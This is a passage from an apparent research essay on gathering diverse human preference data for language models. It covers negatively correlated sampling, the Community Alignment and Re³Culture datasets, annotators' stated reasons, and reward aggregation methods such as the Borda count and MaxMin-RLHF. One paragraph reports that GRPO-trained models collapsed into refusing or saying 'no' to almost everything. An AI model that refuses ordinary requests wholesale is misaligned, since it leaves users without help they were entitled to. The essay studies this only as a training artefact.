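The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matched to the national population by age, gender, education and region. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother. Each prompt came with four short responses written by Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. For the other three, the researchers told the model to write a batch of responses that varied along a particular dimension, then picked one from each end and a balanced one. About 70% of the prompts used an Inglehart–Welzel dimension, and the rest concerned individualism or gender roles. Each participant chose a favourite response to 20 of the prompts.

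A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of these values, excluding default answers. In all five countries the scores centred on the midpoint, with many people in each of the four corners. The countries looked much alike, even though these dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday, non-political prompts explain the difference from the survey. The students in Hanel and colleagues' study also differed more within countries than between them.

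The spread between individuals is probably smaller than it looks. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the researchers divided them evenly. Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time, so a typical American's score on one dimension would rest on about three choices. With so few choices, scores would vary widely even if people picked at random. But preference data consist of single choices, so it matters less whether each person is consistently traditional. When participants rejected the default answer, they chose traditional replies about as often as secular ones, and a dataset without traditional replies would miss those choices.

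### What 21 models wrote

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced response people had seen. On the responses the researchers had labelled, it agreed with them 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension.

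In English, almost all model scores leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, made no consistent difference. More randomness can change an answer's wording without changing its values.

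The models' English answers matched 41% of human preference scores. To get this figure, the researchers counted the people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model.

That comparison probably makes the models look more one-sided than they are. An answer only slightly more secular than the balanced response scored 1, the same as a person's choice of the most secular reply. The researchers also tended to assign each prompt a dimension on which Llama's default answer already leaned one way. And the 41% excludes every time someone preferred the default answer. That share ranged from 35% in India to 61% in the United States, compared with 25% by chance, so many people evidently like the answers models give now.

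A more useful figure for anyone collecting preference data is coverage, the share of four-answer candidate sets that contain at least one answer expressing a given value. Averaged over the models, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival one. If every answer had the same chance p of being traditional, coverage would be

1 − (1 − p)⁴

and 15% coverage would mean that p is about 4%. In that case fewer than 8% of pairs would set a traditional answer against a different kind. A developer who paid for 10,000 comparisons would get fewer than 800 that bear on the question, however varied the annotators were.

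### How uniform models are

Those 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar pattern on religion. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 personal and ethical questions on subjects such as grief, marriage and forgiveness. Only 8.4% of the answers mentioned any religion, religious leader or religious practice, even counting meditation. The researchers had kept the 150 questions, out of 343, on which models fell furthest short of what 1,125 Americans expected, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably higher. In informal trials, they also noticed that a model's tendency to mention religion hardly changed between runs. If that holds, sampling four answers instead of one would seldom add a religious reply.

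The pattern also appears with a different set of values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people on a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values and on choices in everyday scenarios. The people varied widely, while the models formed two tight clusters that favoured self-direction, universalism and benevolence. Part of the gap arose because the models gave higher ratings overall.

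Claims that models are uniform in everything they write are harder to assess. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers also resembled one another, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

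Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these numbers need a better baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Some convergence still remains, since answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither team measured how varied human answers would be. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that compared models with people on standard creativity tasks and found that models' answers resembled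 one another much more than people's did.

Model families may now be diverging in some respects. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared releases from five families of open models between 2024 and 2026 in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Each model's answers became more repetitive, but the families grew further apart on most of the measures that changed, especially vocabulary and how they open and close replies. Such differences in wording do little to help a developer who needs a reply that mentions prayer.

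Preference data may be one cause of the uniformity. In two training pipelines that Qiu and colleagues followed, preference optimisation made the models' content more similar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour typical-sounding text even when the alternatives are equally correct, and notes that collecting more preference data does not remove the effect. A developer that uses last year's model to write this year's candidates may therefore give annotators a slightly narrower choice each year.

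### Asking for four answers at once

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a candidate set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by prompting one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to mark where each begins. The prompt doesn't name any particular value.

This works because the model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context. Under independent sampling, it tends to repeat its usual answer. Adding more models doesn't help if they have the same tendencies. If 21 models each write a traditional answer 4% of the time, a mix of them still produces one 4% of the time. The models can write such answers, but they rarely do by default.

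One of the test prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When GPT-4o answered it four times independently, every reply began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one welcomed the break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested working for just five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. Annotators who disagree about work and rest could show it by choosing from the second set, but the first set gives them almost no way to do so.

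Across the models, the share of response sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. For survival values, it rose from 30% to 53%. If each independently sampled answer had a 4% chance of expressing traditional values, a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt to reach 60%.

Generating the answers together may matter more than the exact wording of the prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for all its answers at once did about as well as verbalized sampling, another prompting technique for increasing variety. Schaeffer and colleagues instead asked for one answer at a time and told the model to be original. The most common idea became less dominant, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been due to chance.

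### What models learned from each kind of candidate

Zhang and colleagues tested whether candidate sets affect training, using the opening prompts from PRISM, which they consider the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. They compared independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, negatively correlated answers from the same model, and PRISM's original answers from 21 models. For each source, GPT-4o played an annotator who always wants one of the four values and picked the best candidate. No people took part, so differences between annotators could not explain differences between the sources.

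They then adapted two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways:

- **Prompt-steering** puts ten examples of preferred answers into the model's instructions and leaves its parameters alone.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate the preferred answers.
- **DPO** trains directly on the comparisons and was applied after supervised fine-tuning.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), also applied after supervised fine-tuning, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to a prompt, the judge scores each against an answer from the dataset, and training favours those that beat the group's average.

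Finally, the judge compared each adapted model with the original on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model expressed the target value no more than the original did. The table gives the average over the four methods and two models, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
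|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 51% (49–62%) | 55% (51–59%) | 72% (53–83%) |
| Secular-rational | 51% (49–53%) | 51% (50–53%) | 59% (54–70%) |
| Survival | 50% (40–58%) | 59% (49–65%) | 73% (43–88%) |
| Self-expression | 57% (43–68%) | 56% (50–63%) | 81% (64–96%) |

Most models barely changed with independent answers, even though the simulated annotator had clear preferences. Using answers from 21 models helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but having one model write varied answers worked much better. DPO gave some of the clearest results, with win rates of 52–63% on the answers from 21 models and 64–96% on the varied, negatively correlated answers from one model. Varied answers helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models' answers already leaned toward, because a model needs contrasting answers to learn a preference in either direction.

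Prompt-steering was the least reliable method. When the researchers used it to steer the smaller model towards survival values, negatively correlated examples gave a win rate of 43%, below the 49% from PRISM's original answers. The GRPO results are also less clear-cut. Models trained on independent answers tended to collapse into refusals, or into saying "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often used a stronger penalty to keep them close to the starting model, which would also have limited what the models learned. In the DPO runs, however, the penalty was the same for all three sources, and the gap remained.

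### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Annotators worked from both the researchers' prompts and their own, and chose the best of four responses at each turn. In the opening turn, three of the responses were negatively correlated and the fourth was Llama's default answer. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. The instructions told annotators to rely on their own opinions, not on what the company might value.

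Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how preferences differ on a single prompt, which PRISM rarely allows. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, enough to start learning an individual's tastes. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

The pool is broad by the standards of preference data, but recruitment ran into familiar problems. The Indian annotators were 69% male, and over 80% had completed post-secondary education. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and staff checked explanations in English. After a second round of recruitment aimed at underrepresented groups, the researchers used an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies to select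 2,215 people who roughly match their countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity. They were less able to balance education.

The supplied prompts also avoid politics and mental health, where many people's values differ most, though annotators could raise these subjects themselves. There is little evidence so far that training on the dataset serves people better. In the comparison with PLURAL, training on it did no better than training on survey-based data at producing replies that people considered typical of their country.

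### How far the argument goes

The case against independent sampling is stronger than the case for this particular replacement. GPT-4o both labelled the preferred answers and judged the results. Even if its idea of "traditional" is crude, a model trained on the independent candidates still failed to learn that idea, so this objection does little to weaken the case against independent sampling. It does weaken the case for the replacement, because a win rate of 80% shows only that the model learned what GPT-4o regards as traditional. A Catholic reader might find the same answers wooden or patronising.

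People in the human survey chose among traditional replies that Llama had written and researchers had selected, so the results cannot show how often they would have preferred something a member of their own community wrote. Zhang and colleagues accept that their evidence for negatively correlated sampling covers only two dimensions. The answers about procrastination suggest that this sampling also brings out other differences, but nobody has measured how many. A model asked for "diverse values" can offer only differences it has learned, so it may miss customs that are poorly recorded.

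Adding varied answers can also distort the vote count. Suppose 60% of annotators want a secular reply to the grieving daughter and 40% want a religious one, and the candidate set contains three similar secular replies and one religious reply. If the secular votes divide evenly, each secular reply gets 20% and the religious one gets 40%. A developer who treats each vote as a win over the three other replies will have the religious reply beating every secular one by two to one, a reward lead of 0.69 points. In a one-on-one comparison, it would have lost by 60 to 40, or 0.41 points. Asking annotators to rank all four replies, or showing them two at a time, avoids this.

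Learning a preference is also different from deciding to act on it. Zhang and colleagues say they don't recommend steering models towards every preference people hold, or releasing a model tuned to any one of the four values. They described survival values to the judge as including an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance, and a model that scored well on that description could be unpleasant to people it treats with distrust. They claim that a developer should be able to find out what people prefer before deciding which preferences to serve.

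### A check before paying annotators

A developer can find out cheaply whether a candidate set is capable of showing a disagreement:

1. Choose about 100 prompts on which users' values probably differ. For each, ask people who know the relevant groups what kinds of reply those groups would want. For the grieving daughter, these might be religious comfort, practical help and the company of friends.
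2. Generate candidate sets exactly as the real project would, and generate a second batch by asking for all the answers at once.
3. Shuffle the answers and label each with the kind of reply it is, allowing "none of these". A model can do most of the labelling if a person checks a sample.
4. Count the sets that contain each kind of reply, and the sets that contain at least two competing kinds. With 100 prompts, a coverage of 15% has a margin of error of about 7 points and a coverage of 60% about 10, so a difference as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found would be obvious.

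Labels are safer than an automatic similarity score. In Qiu and colleagues' study, embedding similarity correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing. A sentence-by-sentence comparison did better, at 0.61. A batch can therefore score as varied just because its wording differs, or as uniform just because every answer is about grief.

If a kind of reply is missing from the candidates, adding annotators will not supply it. The developer can name the missing value in the prompt, generate answers in another language and translate them back, or pay someone from the group to write a reply. Someone from each group should then compare the reply meant for them with the others and say whether it is as well written and helpful. If the religious reply is clumsy, devout annotators may choose the counsellor's reply instead, and the data will show a preference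 for secular comfort.

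## Choosing the situations and recording the reasons

Preference data generally don't record the reasons behind a choice, as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) notes. A devout annotator who picks the counsellor's reply because the religious one is clumsy leaves the same record as an atheist who picks it on principle. Research on value alignment seldom addresses this problem. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

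If annotators choose between replies mostly on accuracy and style, a company could recruit people of every faith and still learn mainly which replies are more accurate and better written. To learn more from a broad pool, it has to pick prompts where annotators' values are likely to affect which reply they prefer, and find out when those values decided the choice.

### The reasons people gave in PRISM

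Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, looked for such reasons in PRISM. They selected 200 participants and took the conversations in which they had raised something important to them or controversial in their community. GPT-5.4 then labelled every reason participants gave, in written feedback on 775 conversations, for preferring some responses over others. Participants mentioned helpfulness in 55.7% of these conversations, factual accuracy in 29.5%, good writing in 17.4% and a range of viewpoints in 11.7%. They mentioned agreement with their own values in only 11.4%, or about 88 conversations.

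Values were not consistently a more common reason for a choice when the two responses differed more in the values they expressed. Yao and colleagues sorted pairs of chosen and rejected responses into four groups by the distance between their expressed values. From the closest group to the most distant, the share of feedback mentioning values was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%. The drop in the last group may be partly an artefact, because the researchers recorded the maximum distance when only one response expressed any values. That group may therefore include many pairs in which one response was a refusal or a bare list of facts.

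The 11.4% figure probably understates how often values mattered. It comes from an open question in which Kirk and colleagues asked for feedback on the whole conversation, including what was good, what was missing and what an ideal exchange would look like. They did not ask in that question why participants had chosen a response. Someone who chose a reply because it matched her view of abortion could answer fully by writing that she wanted more detail. She might also call the reply "helpful" because she agreed with it. And if the candidate replies all expressed similar values, as Zhang and colleagues' work suggests they often do, participants had to choose for other reasons.

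After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues had participants use sliders to rate statements about why they chose a response, such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". One of the statements concerned values. But people's ratings of their reasons closely followed their ratings of how well the response had performed on the same attributes, and the scores clustered near the top of the scale. People who like a reply seem to rate it highly on every attribute. A developer will learn more by asking annotators to name their main reason or rank their reasons than by having them rate each one separately.

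### How Re³Culture collected values

Yao and colleagues built Re³Culture, a dataset from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, to record values directly. They describe it as covering more than 700 participants, and their detailed counts add up to 924 people who filled in value questionnaires. About 500 of these also judged concrete situations, including roughly 100 each in Japan and South Korea. Prolific had only dozens of suitable people in China and Singapore, so the researchers hired local annotation companies to recruit participants there.

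The researchers looked for participants with consistent signs of a long connection to the community. They considered ethnicity, residence, main language, family background and self-identified culture, and did not accept nationality alone. They then sought a spread of ages and genders, along with regions in China, metropolitan and other areas in Japan and South Korea, and ethnic groups in Singapore. They wanted enough people from each part of a community to see how it varies, but did not try to match exact population shares. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which will have excluded some of the people PRISM also missed.

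Participants worked in rounds. In each round they picked an area of life, such as interactions with friends and colleagues, and then did the following:

1. They wrote three to five principles about how people in their culture should behave in that area of life, and ranked them.
2. They chose a question from a prepared pool, such as whether to accept a classmate's exam notes when the classmate expects a favour in return. They rated it from 1 to 5 for its importance to their culture's values, for how differently other cultures would answer it, and for how likely it was to come up in real life. If they gave it less than 4 on any of the three, they had to choose another.
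3. They selected the values that bore on the question from a list of about a dozen, added any that were missing, and ranked them.
4. They wrote an answer guided by that ranking and listed responses that would be inappropriate.

They completed the last two steps twice, once for what they believed their community expects and once for what they personally thought. One Singaporean considered whether a person should stay in the background. Answering for the community, this participant ranked modesty first, then rewarding competence and keeping social harmony. In the personal answer, the participant ranked competence first, then personal growth and being genuine, and left out modesty.

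A model needs to distinguish what a community expects from what would help a particular person, but ordinary preference data don't separate the two. The community's expectations answer the grieving daughter's question if she asks what her aunts will expect at the funeral. They may not answer it if she asks what might help her, because she may want to be alone even if her community expects a house full of visitors.

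The researchers found that personal and perceived-community values were similar but not the same. Part of the difference in the written situations may come from their quality checks, because reviewers returned an annotator's work if more than 80% of the paired answers were too alike. An annotator who agreed with the community would have had to find differences. The questionnaires had no such rule but also showed a gap.

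### Whose answers can stand in for a community's

Yao and colleagues measured how far different groups' value profiles were from the profile of each community's full sample. Random subsets of the community came closest. They matched better than another culture's profile even when they contained fewer people. Sampling only one age group, gender, region or ethnic group also increased the error.

On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 points per value, compared with 0.354 between cultures. The within-culture figure is probably inflated, because small groups differ more by chance. With a standard deviation of 0.8 between individuals, two groups of 30 drawn from the same population would differ by about 0.17 points on average, and two groups of 200 by about 0.06. Still, the result fits Hanel and colleagues' finding that values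 vary more within countries than between them.

The researchers also asked language models to answer as members of each community. Telling a model which culture or person to simulate brought its answers closer to the human profile, but random subsets of real people were closer still. As in earlier studies of simulated respondents, the simulations varied less than people do. They were also closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what participants themselves believed. They tended to match adults under 45 better than older ones, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. A developer who uses simulated annotators may therefore train on what people think their community believes, which some of them privately reject.

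### Questionnaires and concrete situations

Re³Culture contains questionnaires and rankings from the same people, so Yao and colleagues could test whether the questionnaires predict the rankings. For example, if a participant's questionnaire put tradition above self-direction, they checked whether she also ranked tradition higher when both values bore on a particular situation. Across all such pairs, the questionnaires predicted the order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other people's questionnaires did worse as their profiles became less like hers. Her questionnaire therefore captures something about her, but little that would help a model choose between two replies.

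The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. GPT-5.4 assigned each value that participants had ranked to exactly one of Schwartz's ten types, but some values fit more than one. "Respecting people's privacy and boundaries", for example, could belong under self-direction or security. Misclassified values push the result towards 50%. The test also covers only values that a participant had already selected for the situation, and a questionnaire might be better at predicting which values she would select. Neither point justifies inferring someone's preferred reply from how highly she rates "tradition" in general. More specific survey questions, such as whether men have more right to a job than women, require less inference.

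Priorities also changed with the topic. In situations about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity 20.1% of the total weight they assigned to values, and self-direction 15.3%. In situations about personal life choices, they gave self-direction 36.1% and conformity 11.5%. Some of this reversal may come from the lists of values, because the researchers compiled a separate list for each question from language models' answers to it. The list for a question about the law may have included more values related to obeying rules. Even so, a single profile would put these two values in the wrong order for one of the topics.

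Someone therefore has to decide which situations to ask about, and communities did not all choose the same ones. People in all four favoured family, education, work and life choices. Compared with the average of the four, Singaporeans chose situations about religion and politics 2.1 percentage points more often each, while Chinese participants chose family situations 1.3 points more often. These gaps are small, partly because the rules required everyone to cover a different subtopic each time. The differences were larger within broad topics. For example, two communities might choose situations about arts and traditions equally often but pick different ones. A developer can probably use one list of broad topics everywhere, but should let members of each community choose the situations.

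In Re³Culture, language models limited that choice before any participant saw the pool. GPT-5.2 first removed questions that did not seem to require a value judgement. In a test on 100 questions, it removed 12 of the 55 that human labellers would have kept. Later steps kept a question only if web searches suggested that it came up in real life and if models role-playing different cultures gave substantially different answers. If real community members disagree on a question that the models answered similarly, this filter would have removed it. Community members can guard against this by writing some of the questions.

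### When the same answer rests on different values

Recording only the answer would also have hidden some disagreements. Yao and colleagues describe a Singaporean and a Chinese participant who both said, in similar words, that media companies should be responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean ranked only one value, sharing accurate, verified information. The Chinese participant ranked public safety and social order first, followed by holding large platforms accountable for harm.

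A model trained on the two answers would learn that these people agree. But they might disagree about whether to publish an accurate report that could start a panic, since the first person's value favours publishing it and the second person's top value may not. People in the same country can also give the same answer based on different values. Two Singaporeans said that neighbours should not press people to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One stressed educating people with facts and using resources wisely, while the other stressed freedom of choice. If the city ran short of electricity, the second might be slower to accept a compulsory limit. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations and do not report how common such pairs are, so it is unclear how often a developer would be misled.

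To check whether the order of the values mattered, they asked a language model if each written answer fitted its author's ranking. They then swapped the top two values in the ranking and asked again about the same answer.

| Judgement | Original ranking | Top two values swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fits the values | 95.3% | 84.5% |
| Answer also clearly reflects their order | 34.9% | 12.5% |
| Answer conflicts with the values or their order | 4.7% | 15.5% |

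The swap made the fit worse in all four countries, so the order carries some information. But the 95.3% is not independent evidence that people's rankings are sincere, because participants had instructions to write answers guided by their rankings, and reviewers sent back answers driven by a lower-ranked value. The 34.9% figure is more useful to a developer. Even after this checking, only about a third of the answers made it clear which value came first, so a developer who wants to know the order usually has to ask for it.

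Rankings may also carry over to some new situations. They were most similar among people from the same culture considering the same topic, and less similar across cultures or across topics within one culture. If a company knows how Korean annotators rank values in several family disputes, it can make a reasonable first guess about another family dispute, but not about a political one.

### Whether the reasons are real

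People do not always know why they chose something, and asking them for a reason can prompt them to invent one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Their evidence includes PRISM participants who rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One rated a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rating may have depended on which thought came first.

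These are extreme cases. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the same PRISM participant gave two nearly identical items scores that differed by 15 points or more, so most ratings were fairly stable. But if a rating depends on what comes to mind, a list of values could affect it by bringing some things to mind and not others. In Re³Culture, participants ranked values before they wrote their answers, so the list could have influenced what they wrote. When annotators choose first and explain afterwards, the list cannot affect their choice, but the explanation may be a rationalisation.

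Repeating some questions is an easy way to find out how much to trust the answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user. Ten people repeated 75 of its comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be as low as 57% or as high as 79%. Judgements originally marked "slightly better" were less consistent than those marked "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on the stronger judgements. A pluralist should be more careful about discarding weak preferences, since a group might hold many of them, but can give them less weight.

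People who read a question differently can each answer it consistently, so repeating questions cannot detect what Coyne calls fragmentation. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Recording people's reasons can reveal these different readings, so it is worth doing alongside repeated questions.

A developer could have a model infer annotators' reasons instead of asking for them. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes a method in which a model such as GPT-4o is given a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, and infers which features led to the choice. The features cover style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. This costs very little and could help to separate style from content. But the model works from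 the same ambiguous record. Nothing in it distinguishes the devout annotator from the atheist when both chose the counsellor, so the model would probably explain both choices the same way.

### What to collect with each choice

Re³Culture's full procedure is too slow to apply to every comparison. Participants had to complete at least 12 annotations or work for three hours, which suggests about 15 minutes per annotation. The annotation companies charged $15 to $28.50 per participant-hour, including recruitment and checking. At those rates, 1,000 annotations would take 250 hours and cost about $3,800 to $7,100.

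A shorter version could accompany ordinary comparisons on prompts that members of the relevant communities have chosen. The times below are rough guesses, which a pilot should replace with measured times.

| What to record | When | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| How much better the chosen reply is, and whether values, accuracy, usefulness or writing mainly decided it | Every comparison | 15 seconds |
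| A sentence explaining the choice, then up to three values in order | When values mainly decided it | 2 minutes |
| Which reply most people in the annotator's community would choose | When values mainly decided it | 30 seconds |
| The same choice and main reason again, several days later, with the replies in the opposite order | One comparison in ten | 2 minutes 15 seconds |

The instructions should make clear that the initial choice is the annotator's own. Annotators should write their sentence before they see the list of values, so that the list cannot suggest what to write, and they should be free to add their own values. It also helps to ask them to explain a comparison rather than a single rating. In examples from *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who ranked two responses wrote longer explanations and said more about how the responses differed than people who rated each one.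 Annotators for Community Alignment explained many of their choices this way, which shows that collecting written explanations is practical on a large scale.

Suppose a plain comparison takes two minutes and values mainly decide 300 of 1,000 comparisons. The plain comparisons would take about 33 hours and the additions about 20 more, which at $20 an hour would raise the total from about $670 to $1,080. With the extra money, the developer could instead collect about 600 more plain comparisons. Perhaps 180 of those would depend mainly on values, but the data wouldn't show which ones. The additions are therefore a good use of money for prompts on which a pilot has already found that groups disagree, but not for prompts about drafting emails.

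The developer can guard against invented reasons with two further checks. It can ask a randomly chosen fifth of annotators for their choices but not their reasons. If their choices differ from everyone else's, the questions about reasons are probably changing how people judge. It can also test a stated reason by changing the feature the annotator cited. If the devout annotator says she rejected the religious reply because it was clumsy, the developer can show her a well-written version a few days later. If she then chooses it, her original choice was not evidence that she wanted secular comfort.

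## Training on disagreement without averaging it away

Suppose a developer has done all of this well. Its pool matches the population the model will serve, the candidate sets include a good religious reply to the grieving daughter and an equally good secular one, and annotators choose between them because of their values. About 60% of people belong to a group that picks the religious reply with probability 0.9, and the other 40% pick it with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is

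0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

and the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32 points. If the starting model gives both replies equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal trained model gives the religious reply about 96% of the time. It does so for every mourner who sends the same words, including the 40% who mostly don't want it.

Post-stratification cannot help, because the pool already has the right proportions. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight anyway, the gap falls to zero and the model in effect chooses at random, with even odds, for each mourner.

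| Training | How often the model gives the religious reply | First group gets the reply it would choose | Second group gets the reply it would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, population weights | 96% to everyone | 87% | 13% |
| One reward, equal weights | 50% to everyone | 50% | 50% |
| A separate reward for each group | Nearly always to the first group, almost never to the second | 90% | 90% |

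No choice of weights produces the last row, since both groups still share one reward. The ordinary method can do better if the daughter mentions her faith in the prompt, because the reward model can then learn to score replies to believers differently. The problem remains when the prompt omits whatever divides people.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model does not receive. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator was following, which varies when a developer mixes judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness.

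A Bradley–Terry reward model provably resolves hidden disagreement among annotators by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule ranks each response by the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another response from the set. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

With two replies, this amounts to majority rule, but with three it can favour a compromise. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a prayer first, a plain condolence second and a counsellor third, while 40% rank the condolence first, the counsellor second and the prayer third. The prayer beats each rival 60% of the time, so it scores 0.6. The condolence beats the prayer only 40% of the time but beats the counsellor every time, so it scores 0.7 and wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research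 by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), notes the classic complaint that the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that people love or hate.

The result also depends on which other responses are in the candidate set. Without the counsellor response, the prayer would win by 60 to 40. It would also win if the set contained three more near-copies of it, because the condolence would then be compared four times with the kind of response it does worst against. Language models often produce near-copies, and the survey describes a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the set. A developer still has to define how close is too close, and a secular engineer may mistake prayers from different faiths for near-copies.

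Annotators can exploit the rule too. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the counsellor to the condolence, the condolence's score would drop to 0.4 and the prayer would win. Contractors paid by the task have little reason to do this, but organised users who know that a company trains on their feedback might.

A more basic problem is that choices reveal the direction of a preference much better than its strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten. Showing it brings an average gain of 1.2 points, but four out of five users prefer the response without it, so the reward model learns to score that response higher. The researchers proved that no algorithm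 can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also proved that the reward model does rank responses by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. This condition may hold when the variation comes from careless clicking, but not when it comes from a grant mattering far more to one group.

Their own method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range signals that something unrecorded divides the annotators. The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons after removing the labels that distinguished the two. In one version of the method, the responses explained 63% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 53% for harmlessness data, but only 41% when the two were mixed. This drop showed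 that the method could detect that annotators had followed different instructions.

Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate, near the bottom of each range, also made the reward model safer. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, it scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. The same caution would handle religion poorly, because it penalises any reply that divides people and so ranks both the prayer and the counsellor below the plain condolence. For a pluralist, the method is more useful for detecting prompts that need separate treatment.

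### What a single reward costs a minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived what they call an impossibility result. They compare a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences with the best model for one group, and measure the difference in that group's own reward. They prove that this difference is at least proportional to

ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the other groups. The loss therefore cannot vanish for a distinctive group, and the guaranteed minimum rises as the group's share shrinks. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. "Impossibility" is a strong word for it. The theorem shows that one reward cannot be ideal for groups that disagree, but it doesn't show that the resulting model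 is bad for any of them.

Their experiments give a better idea of the size of the problem. GPT-4 simulated annotators with two conflicting preferences, and the researchers varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data. The last column is a new calculation that weights the two accuracies by each group's share of that data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy on data with the same mix |
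|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. But a developer that tested it on data with the same mix would see 68.9% accuracy, slightly higher than with balanced groups, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

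### How far the average can fall

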